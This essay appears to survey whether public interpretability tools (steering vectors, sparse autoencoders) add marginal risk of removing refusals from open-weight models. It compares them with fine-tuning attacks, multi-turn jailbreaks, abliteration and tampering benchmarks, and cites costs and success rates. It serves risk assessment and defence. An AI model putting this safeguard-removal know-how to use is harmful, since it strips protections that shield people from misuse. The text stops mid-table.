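# Do public sparse autoencoders and steering vectors make it easier to remove safeguards from open-weight models?

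## Open models, refusal training and the published interpretability tools

An open-weight model is a language model whose trained parameters, or weights, anyone can download, run and alter. Developers usually train such a model to refuse harmful requests before they release it, but anyone who has the weights can undo that training. Researchers in interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model as it runs, publish tools for many of the same models. These include steering vectors, which push a model's behaviour in a particular direction, sparse autoencoders, which split its internal states into labelled parts, and software for working with both. Some of this research deals directly with refusal. The question is whether publishing it makes refusals easier to remove than they already were. If so, researchers have a reason to filter or withhold some of their work, but otherwise withholding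 it would slow research, including a good deal of safety research, without protecting anyone.

### What a developer can no longer enforce

A model gets most of its knowledge from one long training run on a very large body of text. Refusal training comes later, during fine-tuning, when the developer trains the model further on chosen examples until it follows ordinary instructions and refuses harmful ones. *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (Arditi, Obeso and colleagues, 2024) describes refusal as widespread among chat models and its inner workings as poorly understood. Fine-tuning changes how the model responds to requests but leaves most of its knowledge in place, so a model that has lost its refusals can still give a competent answer.

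When a developer hosts a model, refusal is one safeguard among several. The developer can also screen requests and answers, close accounts, or quickly replace the model with a corrected version. It can do none of this for a copy on someone else's computer. OpenAI acknowledges in its *gpt-oss model card* that a determined attacker could fine-tune its open-weight models to bypass their refusals, and that OpenAI could then neither add protections nor revoke access. According to the *International AI Safety Report* (2025), which an international panel of experts wrote for governments, nobody can roll back all existing copies of a released model or ensure that they all receive safety updates.

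This question matters more as open-weight models improve. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) records that open-weight releases since January 2025, including DeepSeek's R1 and Alibaba's Qwen models, narrowed the gap with the leading closed models. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) treats the misuse of open-weight models as a shared international problem because weights cross borders, a release cannot be reversed, and the safeguards are relatively easy to remove.

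### Activations and steering vectors

A language model splits text into short pieces and passes each piece through a stack of layers. At each layer, it represents the piece as a list of numbers called an activation. In Qwen3-8B, a mid-sized model from Alibaba, the list has 4,096 numbers, so each activation is a point in a space with 4,096 dimensions. A direction in that space is a fixed pattern of change, with some numbers going up and others down in set proportions. Many interpretability researchers think that models store concepts and habits of behaviour as directions, and steering tests this idea in practice.

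To steer a model, a researcher adds a chosen direction to the activation while the model runs:

x' = x + a·v

Here x is the original activation, v is the steering vector, and a is a number that sets how strongly v is applied. A positive a strengthens whatever v represents, and a negative a weakens it. The model continues from the altered activation x', and its weights don't change. In a harmless example from *Qwen-Scope* (2026), a technical report by Alibaba's Qwen team, a Qwen3 model unexpectedly mixed Chinese into its answer to an English prompt. When the team steered against a direction associated with Chinese text, the answer stayed in English.

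Arditi and colleagues obtained the refusal direction by subtraction, the simplest way to get a steering vector. They ran chat models on harmful and harmless instructions, averaged the activations within each group, and subtracted one average from the other. This cancels what the two groups have in common and leaves the direction along which they differ. In the 13 chat models they studied, removing this direction suppressed refusals of harmful requests, and adding it made the models refuse harmless ones. A permanent edit to the weights, called abliteration, can also prevent a model from expressing its refusal direction.

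### Sparse autoencoders

To look for a refusal direction, a researcher has to know beforehand which behaviour is of interest. A sparse autoencoder requires no such choice. It is a second network that rewrites a model's activations as a few active items from a very long list, and for that reason researchers also call it a dictionary. Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues (2024), in *Gemma Scope*, set out its two steps:

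encode: f = σ(W_enc·x + b_enc)

decode: x̂ = W_dec·f + b_dec

The encoder multiplies the activation x by a matrix, adds a constant, and applies a function σ that sets nearly every result to zero. Its output f is much longer than x. Each position in f is a feature, and the number there records how strongly that feature is active. Each feature also has a direction (one column of W_dec). The decoder multiplies the direction of each active feature by the feature's strength, then adds the results and a constant to produce x̂, an approximate copy of x. Training adjusts both matrices so that x̂ is close to x while only a few features are active at once. For Qwen3-8B, the dictionaries in *Qwen-Scope* hold about 65,000 features each, and at most 50 or 100 of them can be active at a time.

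Every feature has a direction, so any feature can take the place of v in the steering formula. A dictionary therefore contains many thousands of candidate steering vectors. The concern is that somebody could search it for a feature tied to refusing and turn that feature down.

Features come without names, however. *Understanding and Steering Llama 3 with Sparse Autoencoders*, a September 2024 post by Goodfire, a company that builds interpretability tools, explains how Goodfire labels them. Software collects passages on which a feature was active, and a language model, in this case Anthropic's Claude, guesses what the passages have in common. That guess becomes the label. The guesses are often good, but many of the most influential features respond to punctuation or formatting marks, and for these Claude tended to name the mark and miss what the feature recorded about the context. Goodfire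 also found that two features can look alike even though one reliably changes the model's behaviour and the other hardly affects it. So a label that mentions refusal does not show that the feature controls refusal.

Sparse autoencoders also take far more computation to produce than refusal directions. For Gemma Scope, Lieberum and colleagues used more than a fifth of the computation used to train GPT-3 and saved about 20 pebibytes of activations to disk (a pebibyte is a little over a million gigabytes). A refusal direction can be computed as the difference between two averages, using a small set of example instructions and no training. Publishing one therefore saves other people very little work, whereas few users of a full set of sparse autoencoders could have built it themselves. Only experiments can settle whether the autoencoders are useful for removing refusals.

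### Finding, artifact, software, finished model

Interpretability papers often come with code, data files and a demonstration page, and disputes about whether to publish tend to treat these as one thing. It helps to distinguish the scientific finding, the artifact (a particular vector or dictionary), the software, and the finished uncensored model.

Arditi and colleagues found that one direction governs refusal in many chat models. Anyone can try this finding on models released after the paper, and nobody can withdraw it once it is known. They also concluded that current safety fine-tuning methods are brittle, which is useful to developers defending their models.

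A published sparse autoencoder or steering vector is a file of numbers that fits only one model, so a person with a different model would need a different file. A *Qwen-Scope* dictionary fits only one layer of one model. The same type of file can be used to weaken or strengthen safeguards. In *Assistant Axis, Gemma Scope 2, SAELens, New Circuit Tracing, and NNsight*, Chanin, Hanna and colleagues (2026) present a published vector that helps protect a 70-billion-parameter Llama model. Capping movement along that vector makes the model give fewer harmful and sycophantic answers, though they add that the cap is "not unbreakable".

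Software is the most general of the four. SAELens is a library for training and using dictionaries, and nnsight is one for reading and changing what happens inside a model. Both have many research uses, and both are easy to replace or soon will be. Lin, Chanin and Hanna (2026) write in *Interp Explorer, Circuit Tracing w/ Attention, and Weight-Sparse Transformers* that building an interpretability tool with a frontier AI model often costs only a few dollars. If that is right, withholding one library would delay a determined person very little.

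Using a model that someone else has already uncensored takes the least expertise. The user doesn't need to understand interpretability or know how the maker removed the refusals. The maker may have used a refusal direction, ordinary fine-tuning, or both, so such a model is evidence about the effect of interpretability research only if we can tell which method the maker used.

### The main public releases

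Most of the large dictionary collections come from a few organisations. Google DeepMind released Gemma Scope and its successor, the OpenMOSS team at Fudan University released Llama Scope, and Alibaba released Qwen-Scope. Goodfire released its collection in January 2025, and *Announcing Open-Source SAEs for Llama 3.3 70B and Llama 3.1 8B* presents the release as a way to speed up interpretability research.

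For refusals, the size of a collection may matter less than whether it was made for base models or chat models, meaning the versions before and after refusal training. Gemma Scope covers mostly base models, as does Qwen-Scope (six of its seven models). Goodfire found that dictionaries from non-chat models or non-chat text transferred less well to chat uses. In *Gemma Scope 2*, McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2025) cite earlier DeepMind results in which most features carried over from base to chat models, but they still adapted a version of every dictionary to the corresponding chat model. A dictionary for a base model may well contain something useful about refusals, but this isn't guaranteed.

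People who want to look at these dictionaries without running anything themselves mostly use Neuronpedia, a free website that Johnny Lin created. It hosts dictionaries from many groups and lets visitors search about 50 million features and vectors and steer models on its servers. According to Neuronpedia's *Llama 3.3 70B, Temporal Feature Analysis, Featured Research, gpt-oss-20b*, the site added Goodfire's dictionary for the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.3 in November 2025, and Goodfire had removed toxic features from it before release. Goodfire marked its own demonstration page and programming interface as deprecated in February 2026, but Neuronpedia still lists the dictionary.

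Releases continued through 2026. Lin and Chanin (2026), in *HeadVis, plus NLA Contributions and more SAEs*, list 14 new dictionaries on the site, several of them made by individual researchers, for Gemma 4, Olmo 3, Qwen 3 and Qwen 3.5 models. Each covers a single layer, and a company donated the computing for two of them. The earlier point about price therefore applies mainly to full suites, which are still projects for large laboratories, since an individual can produce a dictionary for one layer.

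In May 2026, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) introduced networks that describe a model's activations in plain English, in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*. These networks exist for Gemma 3 27B and Llama 3.3 70B. They help a person read a model but do not by themselves change its behaviour, and Lin and Chanin (2026) warn in *Natural Language Autoencoders* that they sometimes make things up. Meanwhile, the Google DeepMind team says in *Announcing Gemma Scope 2* that it has given basic research on dictionaries a lower priority, though it hopes others will find them useful.

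| Dictionaries | Date | Models covered | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma Scope | August 2024 | Gemma 2 2B and 9B, every layer; 27B, selected layers | Lieberum and colleagues |
| Llama Scope | 2024 | Llama 3.1 8B | Neuronpedia |
| Goodfire's Llama autoencoders | January 2025 | Llama 3.1 8B and Llama 3.3 70B, one layer each | Goodfire |
| gpt-oss autoencoders | On Neuronpedia from November 2025 | gpt-oss-20b | Neuronpedia |
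| Gemma Scope 2 | December 2025 | Gemma 3 in five sizes from 270M to 27B, base and chat, every layer | McDougall and colleagues |
| Qwen-Scope | May 2026 | Seven Qwen3 and Qwen3.5 models from 1.7B to 35B, every layer | *Qwen-Scope* |
| Gemma 4 autoencoders | June 2026 | Gemma 4 31B, E4B and E2B, one layer each | Lin and Chanin |

### The alternatives

A person who wants answers that a model normally refuses can get them without any of these tools. One way is to fine-tune the model. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) summarises a growing body of experiments in which a little further training undid a model's safety training at low cost. Another way is a prompt attack, in which the person words the input so that the unaltered model answers anyway. The person can also download an uncensored derivative, a published copy of an open-weight model whose refusals somebody else has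 deliberately removed.

Experimenters can compare all of these routes by harmful compliance rate, the share of harmful test requests that a model answers instead of refusing. The marginal uplift of a published vector or dictionary is what it adds beyond the best alternative the same person already had.

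## How added risk is measured against what was already possible

Even if a steering vector stops a model from refusing, publishing it may not make anyone more dangerous, because the person using it might have got the same answers another way. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) offers a framework for assessing the marginal risk of open models, defined as how much they increase the risk of intentional misuse beyond what closed models or older technologies, such as web search, already allow. The framework was designed for whole models, such as Llama 2 and the image generator Stable Diffusion, but the same reasoning applies to a steering vector or sparse autoencoder published for a model.

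### The six steps

The framework comes from threat modelling, the practice in computer security of spelling out who might attack a system and how. The first step is to identify the misuse, how someone would carry it out, and what resources they have. For a published dictionary, a useful description of the threat would name the model the dictionary fits, the kind of request, and the person, such as a fraudster with some programming experience who wants a small chat model to write scam messages. "Someone could switch off the safety features" is too vague. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) reports that most organisations don't systematically list the ways people could misuse their systems.

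The next two steps assess how much of this harm already happens without the new artifact and what already limits it. Our fraudster could write the messages by hand, fine-tune the model, or download an uncensored derivative. The existing defences include refusal training, spam filters, banks' fraud checks and the police. A steering vector weakens only refusal training, so a message from a steered model meets the same spam filter as any other.

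The fourth step is evidence of marginal risk, which for a vector or dictionary requires an experiment. Researchers have to test the same model on the same harmful requests with the artifact and with the alternatives, then compare the results. A demonstration of the artifact alone can't provide this evidence, however striking it is.

The fifth step is to assess how easily defenders could respond to the new risk. A hosting site can delete a published vector, but copies will remain, and anyone can compute a refusal direction again. Developers could also try to harden their next model. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) lists the kinds of tampering such a model would have to withstand, including steering, fine-tuning, direct editing of the weights and pruning. Current off-the-shelf safeguards typically fail across this range of attacks. Making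 a model resistant to steering alone would therefore achieve little while fine-tuning still worked.

Last, the assessor states the uncertainties and assumptions. For a steering vector, these include whether a result on a small model holds for a large one, and whether the experimenters put as much effort into the alternatives as into the vector. The assessor also has to make assumptions about future models, which may resist some methods better than others.

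Kapoor and colleagues applied the six steps to seven published studies, one for each of seven kinds of misuse, and found the analysis incomplete in six of them. A study of biological weapons identified its threat clearly but made no comparison with information already on the internet, and did not consider that someone might get round a closed model's safeguards. A study of disinformation showed that language models make text cheaper to produce, but did not examine the cost of distributing it, which Kapoor and colleagues think is probably the larger expense. They concluded that none of these six studies could by itself show that open models had increased the risk to society, though they did not conclude that the studies were wrong.

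They also assessed two cases. They judged the marginal risk low for automated searches for software vulnerabilities, since attackers already had tools for this and defenders could use the new models too. They judged it considerable for sexual images of real people made without their consent. Open image models could be fine-tuned to depict a specific person, and once somebody had shared such a model, people with no expertise could use it on an ordinary laptop. Both judgements apply to early 2024, and the authors expected marginal risk to change as models and defences improved. The second case suggests that a finished model anyone can run may matter more than the technique used to make it.

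### Marginal uplift

The fourth step amounts to subtracting the outcome with the person's best alternative from the outcome with the artifact, which gives the marginal uplift U:

U = Y(artifact) − max[Y(alternative 1), Y(alternative 2), ...]

Y is the outcome the experimenter chooses to measure, such as the harmful compliance rate. Using the best alternative as the baseline matters as much as subtracting the baseline, because almost any method looks impressive next to a weak alternative.

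In an invented example, an untouched chat model answers 2% of the harmful requests in a test. It answers 90% after fine-tuning, or 92% with a published steering vector instead. The vector's naive uplift is 90 points, measured against the untouched model. But a person who could have fine-tuned the model gains only 2 points from the vector, which is its marginal uplift. If the test had 100 requests, those 2 points would be two extra answers, too few to rule out chance. If an uncensored derivative of the same model answers 95%, the vector's marginal uplift becomes −3 points, and a person who wanted the most answers would ignore the vector.

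Such differences are best reported in percentage points rather than as relative changes. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) gives the example that a 5% rise in deaths from heart attacks would be far worse than a 5% rise in deaths from sharks, because heart attacks kill so many more people. Similarly, a vector that raises compliance from 1% to 2% doubles it but adds only one percentage point.

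Compliance is only one possible outcome to measure. A steering vector that barely increases it could still save effort, so the table extends the invented example to time, money and skill.

| Invented figures | Fine-tuning | Published vector | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful compliance rate | 90% | 92% | 2 points |
| Working time | 6 hours | 1 hour | 5 hours saved |
| Computing cost | $30 | $1 | $29 saved |
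| Skill needed | Preparing examples and running a training job | Running software that alters activations | Different, hard to rank |

On these figures, the vector is mainly a convenience. Saving five hours and $29 adds to the risk only if that time and expense would have stopped somebody. They are unlikely to stop a person with a serious plan to cause harm, though they might stop somebody acting on a whim. If fine-tuning had cost $30,000 and taken a specialist team a month, the practical uplift would be very large, even with the same 2 points of extra compliance. A comparison of compliance rates should therefore also report the money, time and expertise each method required.

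### Whose alternatives?

The best alternative depends on a person's skills and resources. Tse and colleagues distinguish four groups. Ordinary users rely on published bypass tools and do not alter weights. Skilled developers can fine-tune or edit a model on a single machine with publicly available tools. The two more capable groups are professional teams and actors with resources comparable to those of a model developer.

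A specialist who can fine-tune can already make a model highly compliant, so a published refusal direction can save them some work but hardly lets them do anything new. A large set of sparse autoencoders is slightly different because few specialists could afford to train one. But however expensive the set was to make, it gives the specialist uplift only if it removes refusals better or more cheaply than fine-tuning does.

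A novice who can only download and run a model can't use a bare steering vector, because applying one takes software and some understanding of the model. The novice's lower baseline therefore doesn't necessarily mean a larger uplift. The realistic alternatives are a published prompt attack or an uncensored derivative. Interpretability research can still affect the novice indirectly because, as Tse and colleagues point out, a more capable group can strip a model's safeguards and release the result for ordinary users to download. The novice's uplift then depends on whether published research led people to make derivatives that would otherwise have been worse, appeared later or not existed. The supply of derivatives also depends on hosting sites. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, removing a model from such a site puts a significant barrier in front of many casual malicious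 users, though motivated people can still find copies elsewhere.

The third case is a model that came out an hour ago. Nobody has published an uncensored derivative yet, so novices have only prompt attacks. Vectors and dictionaries made for older models don't fit it, but the method for finding a refusal direction carries over, along with the software. Here the natural measure of uplift is time. If that method produced the first derivative after three hours, and fine-tuning would have produced one after two days, the research gave novices a head start of 45 hours. After that its contribution to compliance would be whatever difference in quality remained between the two derivatives. (These figures are invented too.)

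Such a head start could be longer for the largest models. Tse and colleagues note that serving and fine-tuning them takes substantial computing power and expertise, which concentrates the risk among well-resourced actors. Fine-tuning generally needs more hardware than running a model, so a method that only requires running the model could widen that group somewhat. This is a reason to test large models separately rather than assume that results from small ones apply to them.

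Cybersecurity risk modellers already specify the type of attacker before making any estimates. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) sets out scenarios that each combine a type of attacker, a target and a method, such as ransomware against a small business. Each scenario has its own baseline, and the marginal risk is the risk AI adds to it. Those baselines assume no significant use of AI, whereas comparing a steering vector with fine-tuning assumes that open-weight models are already available. Critics of marginal risk have focused on this choice of baseline.

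### Moving baselines and small additions

Critics of marginal risk mainly object that the baseline rises with every release. *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* contrasts a "pre-AI" baseline, such as the technology of 2023, with a "post-AI" baseline that includes the most risk-enabling models already available. Developers' safety policies are inconsistent about which one they use. Against a post-AI baseline, each new model can seem to add little risk even when the total increase since 2023 is large. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) calls judging open-weight releases against earlier ones "a slippery slope, and bad risk management policy."

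Competition makes this worse. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) notes that version 3.0 of Google DeepMind's safety framework formally allows the company to justify a deployment by how little risk it adds relative to competitors, and lowers the company's score for this. *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors*, a study of such policies by the AI governance research centre GovAI, warns that standards could erode in two ways. One company could weaken its protections and lead many others to do the same at once, or everyone's standards could slip so gradually that nobody notices.

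Measuring added risk against existing alternatives can be circular when earlier interpretability research helped create those alternatives. Suppose that people used refusal directions to make half of the uncensored models now in circulation. Anyone assessing a new refusal direction would count those models among the alternatives and conclude that the new file adds almost nothing. Assessors can avoid this problem by using two baselines. They can compare a new file with what people can do today when deciding whether to publish it, and use what people could have done with fine-tuning and prompt attacks alone as the baseline when judging whether this whole line of research has made safeguards easier to remove.

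The *International AI Safety Report 2026* warns that successive releases can raise total risk substantially even if each one seems acceptable by itself. Compliance rates have limited room to rise, since a method that already gets 90% can gain at most 10 percentage points, but savings in effort can keep compounding. If ten successive tools each cut the working time by a third, a 24-hour job would take about 25 minutes, even though no single tool would have seemed decisive.

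Some critics reject the concept of marginal risk altogether. The LessWrong post *marginal risk is bs* calls it an excuse to keep building dangerous systems and compares AI developers to a careless virology laboratory with a 1% chance each month of starting a pandemic. The comparison works for accidents, but subtracting the existing risk gives the right answer there too. A second careless laboratory creates a separate chance of a pandemic, so its marginal risk is almost the full 1%, and the existence of the first is no excuse. Routes around refusal training are different because they mostly substitute for one another. A person who already has an uncensored model does not get a second opportunity to do harm by downloading a vector that has the same effect. The argument from marginal risk is therefore sound only to the extent that people already have a good alternative.

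Evaluators can account for this drift by reporting added risk relative to both what was possible on a fixed reference date and what is possible now. Tse and colleagues similarly recommend that model developers periodically review whether the cumulative trend in capabilities has changed the appropriate threshold for release. Publishers of sparse autoencoders and steering software could also record how much time and skill it took to remove a model's refusals in, say, 2023, and how much it takes now.

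### From an answered request to actual harm

Compliance rates do not directly measure harm. A model may answer a dangerous question wrongly, or correctly but with nothing that a web search would not have found. Kapoor and colleagues cite two studies from early 2024 in which language models did not significantly improve people's access to the information needed for a biological attack, compared with the internet. They add that information may not be the main barrier, because an attacker must also obtain materials and carry out laboratory work.

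That objection lowers the estimated absolute risk of every method of removing safeguards by a similar amount, so the comparison between methods still holds if their answers are equally good. If a vector makes a model answer more requests but answer them badly, the compliance rate overstates how well the vector works. Experiments therefore need to measure answer quality and the model's remaining abilities as well as refusals.

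The 2024 studies also can't settle the question for newer models. Tse and colleagues cite evidence that the "safety gap", the difference in dangerous capability between a model with its safeguards and the same model without them, widens as models get larger. A strong model with a 90% compliance rate could enable much more harm than a weak model with the same rate, because the weak model's answers are of little use to an attacker. A 2-point uplift therefore doesn't correspond to a fixed increase in danger, and results from different models can't simply be averaged.

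### How official bodies use the idea

The US government adopted marginal risk early. The National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), an agency of the Department of Commerce, defined it in *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights* (2024), a report called for by a 2023 executive order. Under the definition in the *Background* chapter, a risk is marginal only if it is larger for open-weight models than for closed ones, larger than for existing technologies such as search engines, and larger for future models than for those already released. The baseline for the last condition therefore moves as new models are released. NTIA argued for this condition because nobody can take back released weights, so a restriction works best on models that are still to come. It also rejected the crudest use of marginal risk, saying that the existence of other unsafe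 systems does not make it wise to distribute an unsafe open model.

NTIA had trouble applying its own test of marginal risk. Nextgov's *NTIA advocates open AI model weights in report to White House* (2024) quotes the agency as admitting that "quantifying the marginal risks and benefits is extremely difficult" even with perfect forecasts of what models will be able to do. In *Policy Approaches and Recommendations*, NTIA opposed restricting open weights and favoured gathering better evidence. Its judgement applied to the models and research of mid-2024.

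Two years later, the concept is still in use, but added risk remains hard to measure. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* presents the concept as one approach to open-weight models and calls the estimates complex and dependent on context. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, uses it to decide which dangers a developer's safety framework should cover, and excludes models that are merely "a similarly effective alternative to existing tools". *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) says it is unclear how much risk open-weight models will add compared with closed ones.

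Tse and colleagues go furthest in turning the idea into a rule. They would require the most intensive testing for open-weight models that surpass the most capable closed models, standard evaluations for those that match them, and lighter measures for those well below. The rule is practical, but it has the weakness that critics of moving baselines describe. As closed models improve, a given open-weight model moves into a category with lighter requirements without becoming any less capable.

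All of these bodies apply the idea to whole models, and NTIA noted that evidence that would justify holding a model back may appear only after its release. Interpretability researchers are in a better position because the model that their vector or dictionary fits is usually already public. Before deciding whether to publish the vector or dictionary, they can compare it with fine-tuning, prompt attacks and existing derivatives of the model.

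## What fine-tuning and prompt attacks already achieve

Since 2023, researchers have measured attacks that don't use published steering vectors or sparse autoencoders, starting with fine-tuning. A few groups have now run several kinds of attack on the same models.

### Fine-tuning

Refusal training is a kind of fine-tuning, so more fine-tuning can reverse it. After training on harmful requests paired with compliant answers, a model soon complies with similar requests. An early target was GPT-3.5, which OpenAI hosted but let customers fine-tune. Che, Casper and colleagues (2025) recall in *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities* that ten examples were enough to make it answer requests it normally refused. *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* (2023) reports that training on ordinary, harmless data also weakens refusals, but to a lesser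 extent. A company that adapts an open-weight model can therefore weaken its safeguards by accident.

In the same month, Lermen, Rogers-Smith and Ladish (2023), in *LoRA Fine-tuning Efficiently Undoes Safety Training in Llama 2-Chat 70B*, tried to remove the safety training from a large open-weight model with one graphics processor and less than $200. Meta had invested heavily in that training. They used LoRA, which trains a small add-on to the weights and leaves the original weights unchanged. Afterwards the 70-billion-parameter model refused only about 1% of harmful instructions on two benchmarks, and it kept its abilities on two general tests.

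Within a year the price had fallen to a few dollars or less. *Badllama 3* (2024) reports that standard fine-tuning removed the safeguards from the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 in five minutes for under 50 cents, and from the 70-billion-parameter version in 45 minutes for under $2.50. Newer methods were three to five times faster. The result can be shared as a file of less than 100 megabytes that other people can attach to their own copies of the model.

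At these prices, compute can't be much of an obstacle for models of this size. Using a refusal direction instead could save at most about $2.50 on Llama 3 70B.

The saving could be larger for the biggest models. Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues (2025), in *The Safety Gap Toolkit*, built software that removes a model's safeguards and then measures what the model will do. The software could handle models of up to roughly 300 billion parameters on a server with eight high-end graphics processors. For the 405-billion-parameter Llama 3.1, they had to write separate code and fine-tune a compressed version. They could not remove the refusal direction from it, so fine-tuning was the method that worked at that size.

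Before the fine-tuning, which used 51 training examples, most of the Llama models typically complied with fewer than 5% of dangerous requests. Afterwards, they complied with up to 95%. (The exception was Llama 3.3 70B, which complied much more often to begin with.) The models' accuracy on multiple-choice questions about biological hazards hardly changed. It ranged from about 55% for the smallest model to 85% for the largest.

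### OpenAI's worst-case test

An attacker with more resources might go beyond removing refusals and train the model to be better at something dangerous. OpenAI tested for this before it released gpt-oss in August 2025. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) call this kind of training malicious fine-tuning in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*. For biology, they let the model browse the web and used reinforcement learning, which rewards good results, to train it on tasks related to creating biological threats. For cybersecurity, they trained it to write and run code in capture-the-flag challenges, which involve breaking into a practice system.

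Both altered models still did worse than o3, a closed OpenAI model that fell below the company's "High" risk level in the two fields. The release might slightly raise biological capability beyond what other open-weight models already offered. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that on most of the biology tests, at least one other open-weight model already scored at or near gpt-oss-120b's level.

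Few attackers could match OpenAI's training methods, so the test is fairly demanding. But OpenAI was assessing its own product. In its second comparison, gpt-oss added little partly because others had already released capable models, and critics of marginal risk object to this kind of moving baseline. The result also covers only one model in August 2025, so a stronger open-weight model would need a new test.

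Wallace and colleagues measured dangerous capability, whereas the other fine-tuning experiments mostly measured willingness to answer. A published refusal direction or dictionary can change a model's willingness to answer, but it does not add knowledge of biology or hacking. Further training is the relevant route for someone who wants the model to know more.

### Prompt attacks

In a prompt attack, a person disguises a harmful request or leads up to it over several turns of conversation. This requires no training hardware or understanding of weights, and often no originality, because people share prompts that have worked. But the attack leaves the model's refusal training intact, so the person has to repeat it in each new conversation, where it may fail. This may not matter to someone with a single question, but someone who has two hundred linked questions, for example while developing malware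 over several weeks, would probably prefer a model that no longer refuses.

A user who runs an open-weight model at home can try to remove its safeguards as often as they like, and no developer sees the failed attempts or closes the user's account.

Repeated attempts make attacks much more likely to succeed. In *AutoAdv* (2025), an automated system that writes and revises prompts succeeded 35% of the time in a single turn and 86% of the time over five turns. The paper attributes this to the system learning from each reply and gradually wearing down the model's defences. However, repetition alone might account for much of the gain, since five independent attempts with a 35% chance each would succeed at least once in 88% of cases. Real attempts at the same request aren't independent, so the calculation doesn't refute the paper's explanation, but it does show that a low success rate per attempt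 gives little protection to a model that anyone can query without limit.

Very large models are vulnerable too. *Replicating TEMPEST at Scale* (2025) tested ten of them with automated conversations aimed at eliciting 100 harmful behaviours. Seventy-nine of the behaviours were elicited from at least eight models, including 19 from all ten. Only three were elicited from five models or fewer. The more resistant models were weaker on some subjects than others. MiniMax M2, an open-weight model, complied with 10% of the attempts concerning violence but 70% of those concerning privacy. These differences don't show up in averages, but they matter to someone interested in only one subject.

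The success of jailbreak prompts varies widely between models, even within a family. *Multi-turn Jailbreaking Attack in Multi-Modal Large Language Models* (2026) reports success rates of up to 91.5% against LLaVA-7B, an open model that takes images and text, and noticeably lower rates against the 13-billion-parameter version. The paper suggests that the larger model has stronger safety training, but one pair of models is weak evidence that size matters in general. The best result against a closed model was 82.3%, on Gemini 2.0 Flash. According to *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* (2026), even models trained in the same way can be vulnerable to different prompts, so an attacker who relies on prompts may have to search for new ones for each model.

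Better collections of prompts reduce that search. *MultiBreak* (2026) is a benchmark of multi-turn attacks generated entirely with open models. Its first-attempt success rate on a DeepSeek model was more than 50% higher than that of the strongest earlier collection. The scripted conversations don't depend on the model's replies, so a person could reuse them without knowing why they work.

Success rates from different papers can't be compared directly, because they depend heavily on who or what judges success. In *GRAF* (2025), the same multi-turn attack on the same requests and models succeeded 10.3% of the time on average when a language model judged the answers, and 83.3% of the time when software only searched them for refusal phrases. Individual models ranged from 2% to 18.5% by the first method and from 54% to 98% by the second. An irrelevant reply contains no refusal, so the software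 counts it as a success. We therefore can't tell from the 86% in *AutoAdv* and the 95% in Dombrowski and colleagues which kind of attack works better.

### Prompts, activations and weights compared

Che and colleagues compared 11 attacks on models derived from the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3. Five used only prompts. Three of these searched automatically for effective strings of text, one had a language model propose and improve prompts, and one used a prompt written by hand. The other six attacks tampered with the model itself. Two perturbed its internal activations, one pruned the weights that mattered least, and three fine-tuned it, one on harmless text and two on material chosen to bring back the suppressed behaviour.

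Most of the experiment concerned unlearning, a safeguard that tries to erase hazardous knowledge, whereas refusal training only trains the model to withhold it. Che and colleagues made or obtained 65 models that had supposedly unlearned dangerous biology. On 64 of them, the better of the two targeted fine-tuning attacks did at least as well as the best prompt attack. The most successful unlearning cut a model's accuracy on the biology questions from 70% to 26%, about the same as guessing. The best prompt attack raised that model's accuracy to 28%, and the best tampering attack raised it to 66%. The UK AI Security Institute also contributed a prompt attack, which the fine-tuning attacks matched or beat on 60 of the 65 models.

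They then tested attacks on refusal in nine models. One was Meta's original, seven had extra training to resist attacks, and the ninth was an uncensored version. Targeted fine-tuning beat the best of the five prompt attacks on every model except the uncensored one, which had little refusal left to remove. It did not generally beat Cascade, a commercial multi-turn attack from Haize Labs, and these two were the strongest attacks. Nine models from one family are too few for a precise ranking, and a very good prompt attack may be about as effective as fine-tuning.

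Fine-tuning also needed the least computation of the automated attacks. Che and colleagues counted forward passes, in which the model processes its input, and backward passes, which work out what to change to get a better result. Fine-tuning took at most 16 of each. Attacks that disturbed the model's activations took 600 of each, and the automated prompt attacks took between 630 and 25,600 forward passes. The passes varied in length, so these counts are only a rough guide to computation. The automated prompts were designed to work for any request, so an attacker runs the search only once but has to include the resulting text with every request. The handwritten prompt needed no computation.

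The two attacks on activations are the closest thing in this experiment to a steering vector, but the experimenters found each disturbance by repeated trial and adjustment, not by subtracting averages or training a dictionary. The weaker results of these attacks therefore don't show that published vectors or dictionaries would also be weaker.

Attackers can also combine fine-tuning with prompt attacks. *Jailbreak-Tuning* (2025) studies fine-tuning that trains a model to comply when a particular prompt attack is used. On GPT-4, the combination had the greatest effect, and the fine-tuning had little effect on requests made without the attack prompt. Three attacks that used prompts alone were "much less severe" than the combination, which scored above 0.8 on StrongREJECT. In this test, which several other groups also use, a language model rates each answer from 0 to 1 for whether it complies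 and how specific and convincing it is, so the score is not quite a compliance rate.

### Nine attacks on 21 models

Hossain, Kowal and colleagues (2026) ran the broadest comparison of tampering methods, *TamperBench*. They attacked 21 open-weight models from the Llama, Qwen and Mistral families, none larger than 8 billion parameters, in nine ways. For each pair of model and attack, they tried 40 configurations and kept the one with the highest StrongREJECT score, as long as the model lost no more than 10% of its original score on MMLU-Pro, a test of general knowledge and reasoning.

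| Attack | StrongREJECT score afterwards |
|---|---|
| Fine-tuning combined with a prompt attack, "competing objectives" version | 0.84 on average, and the highest of all nine on 14 models |
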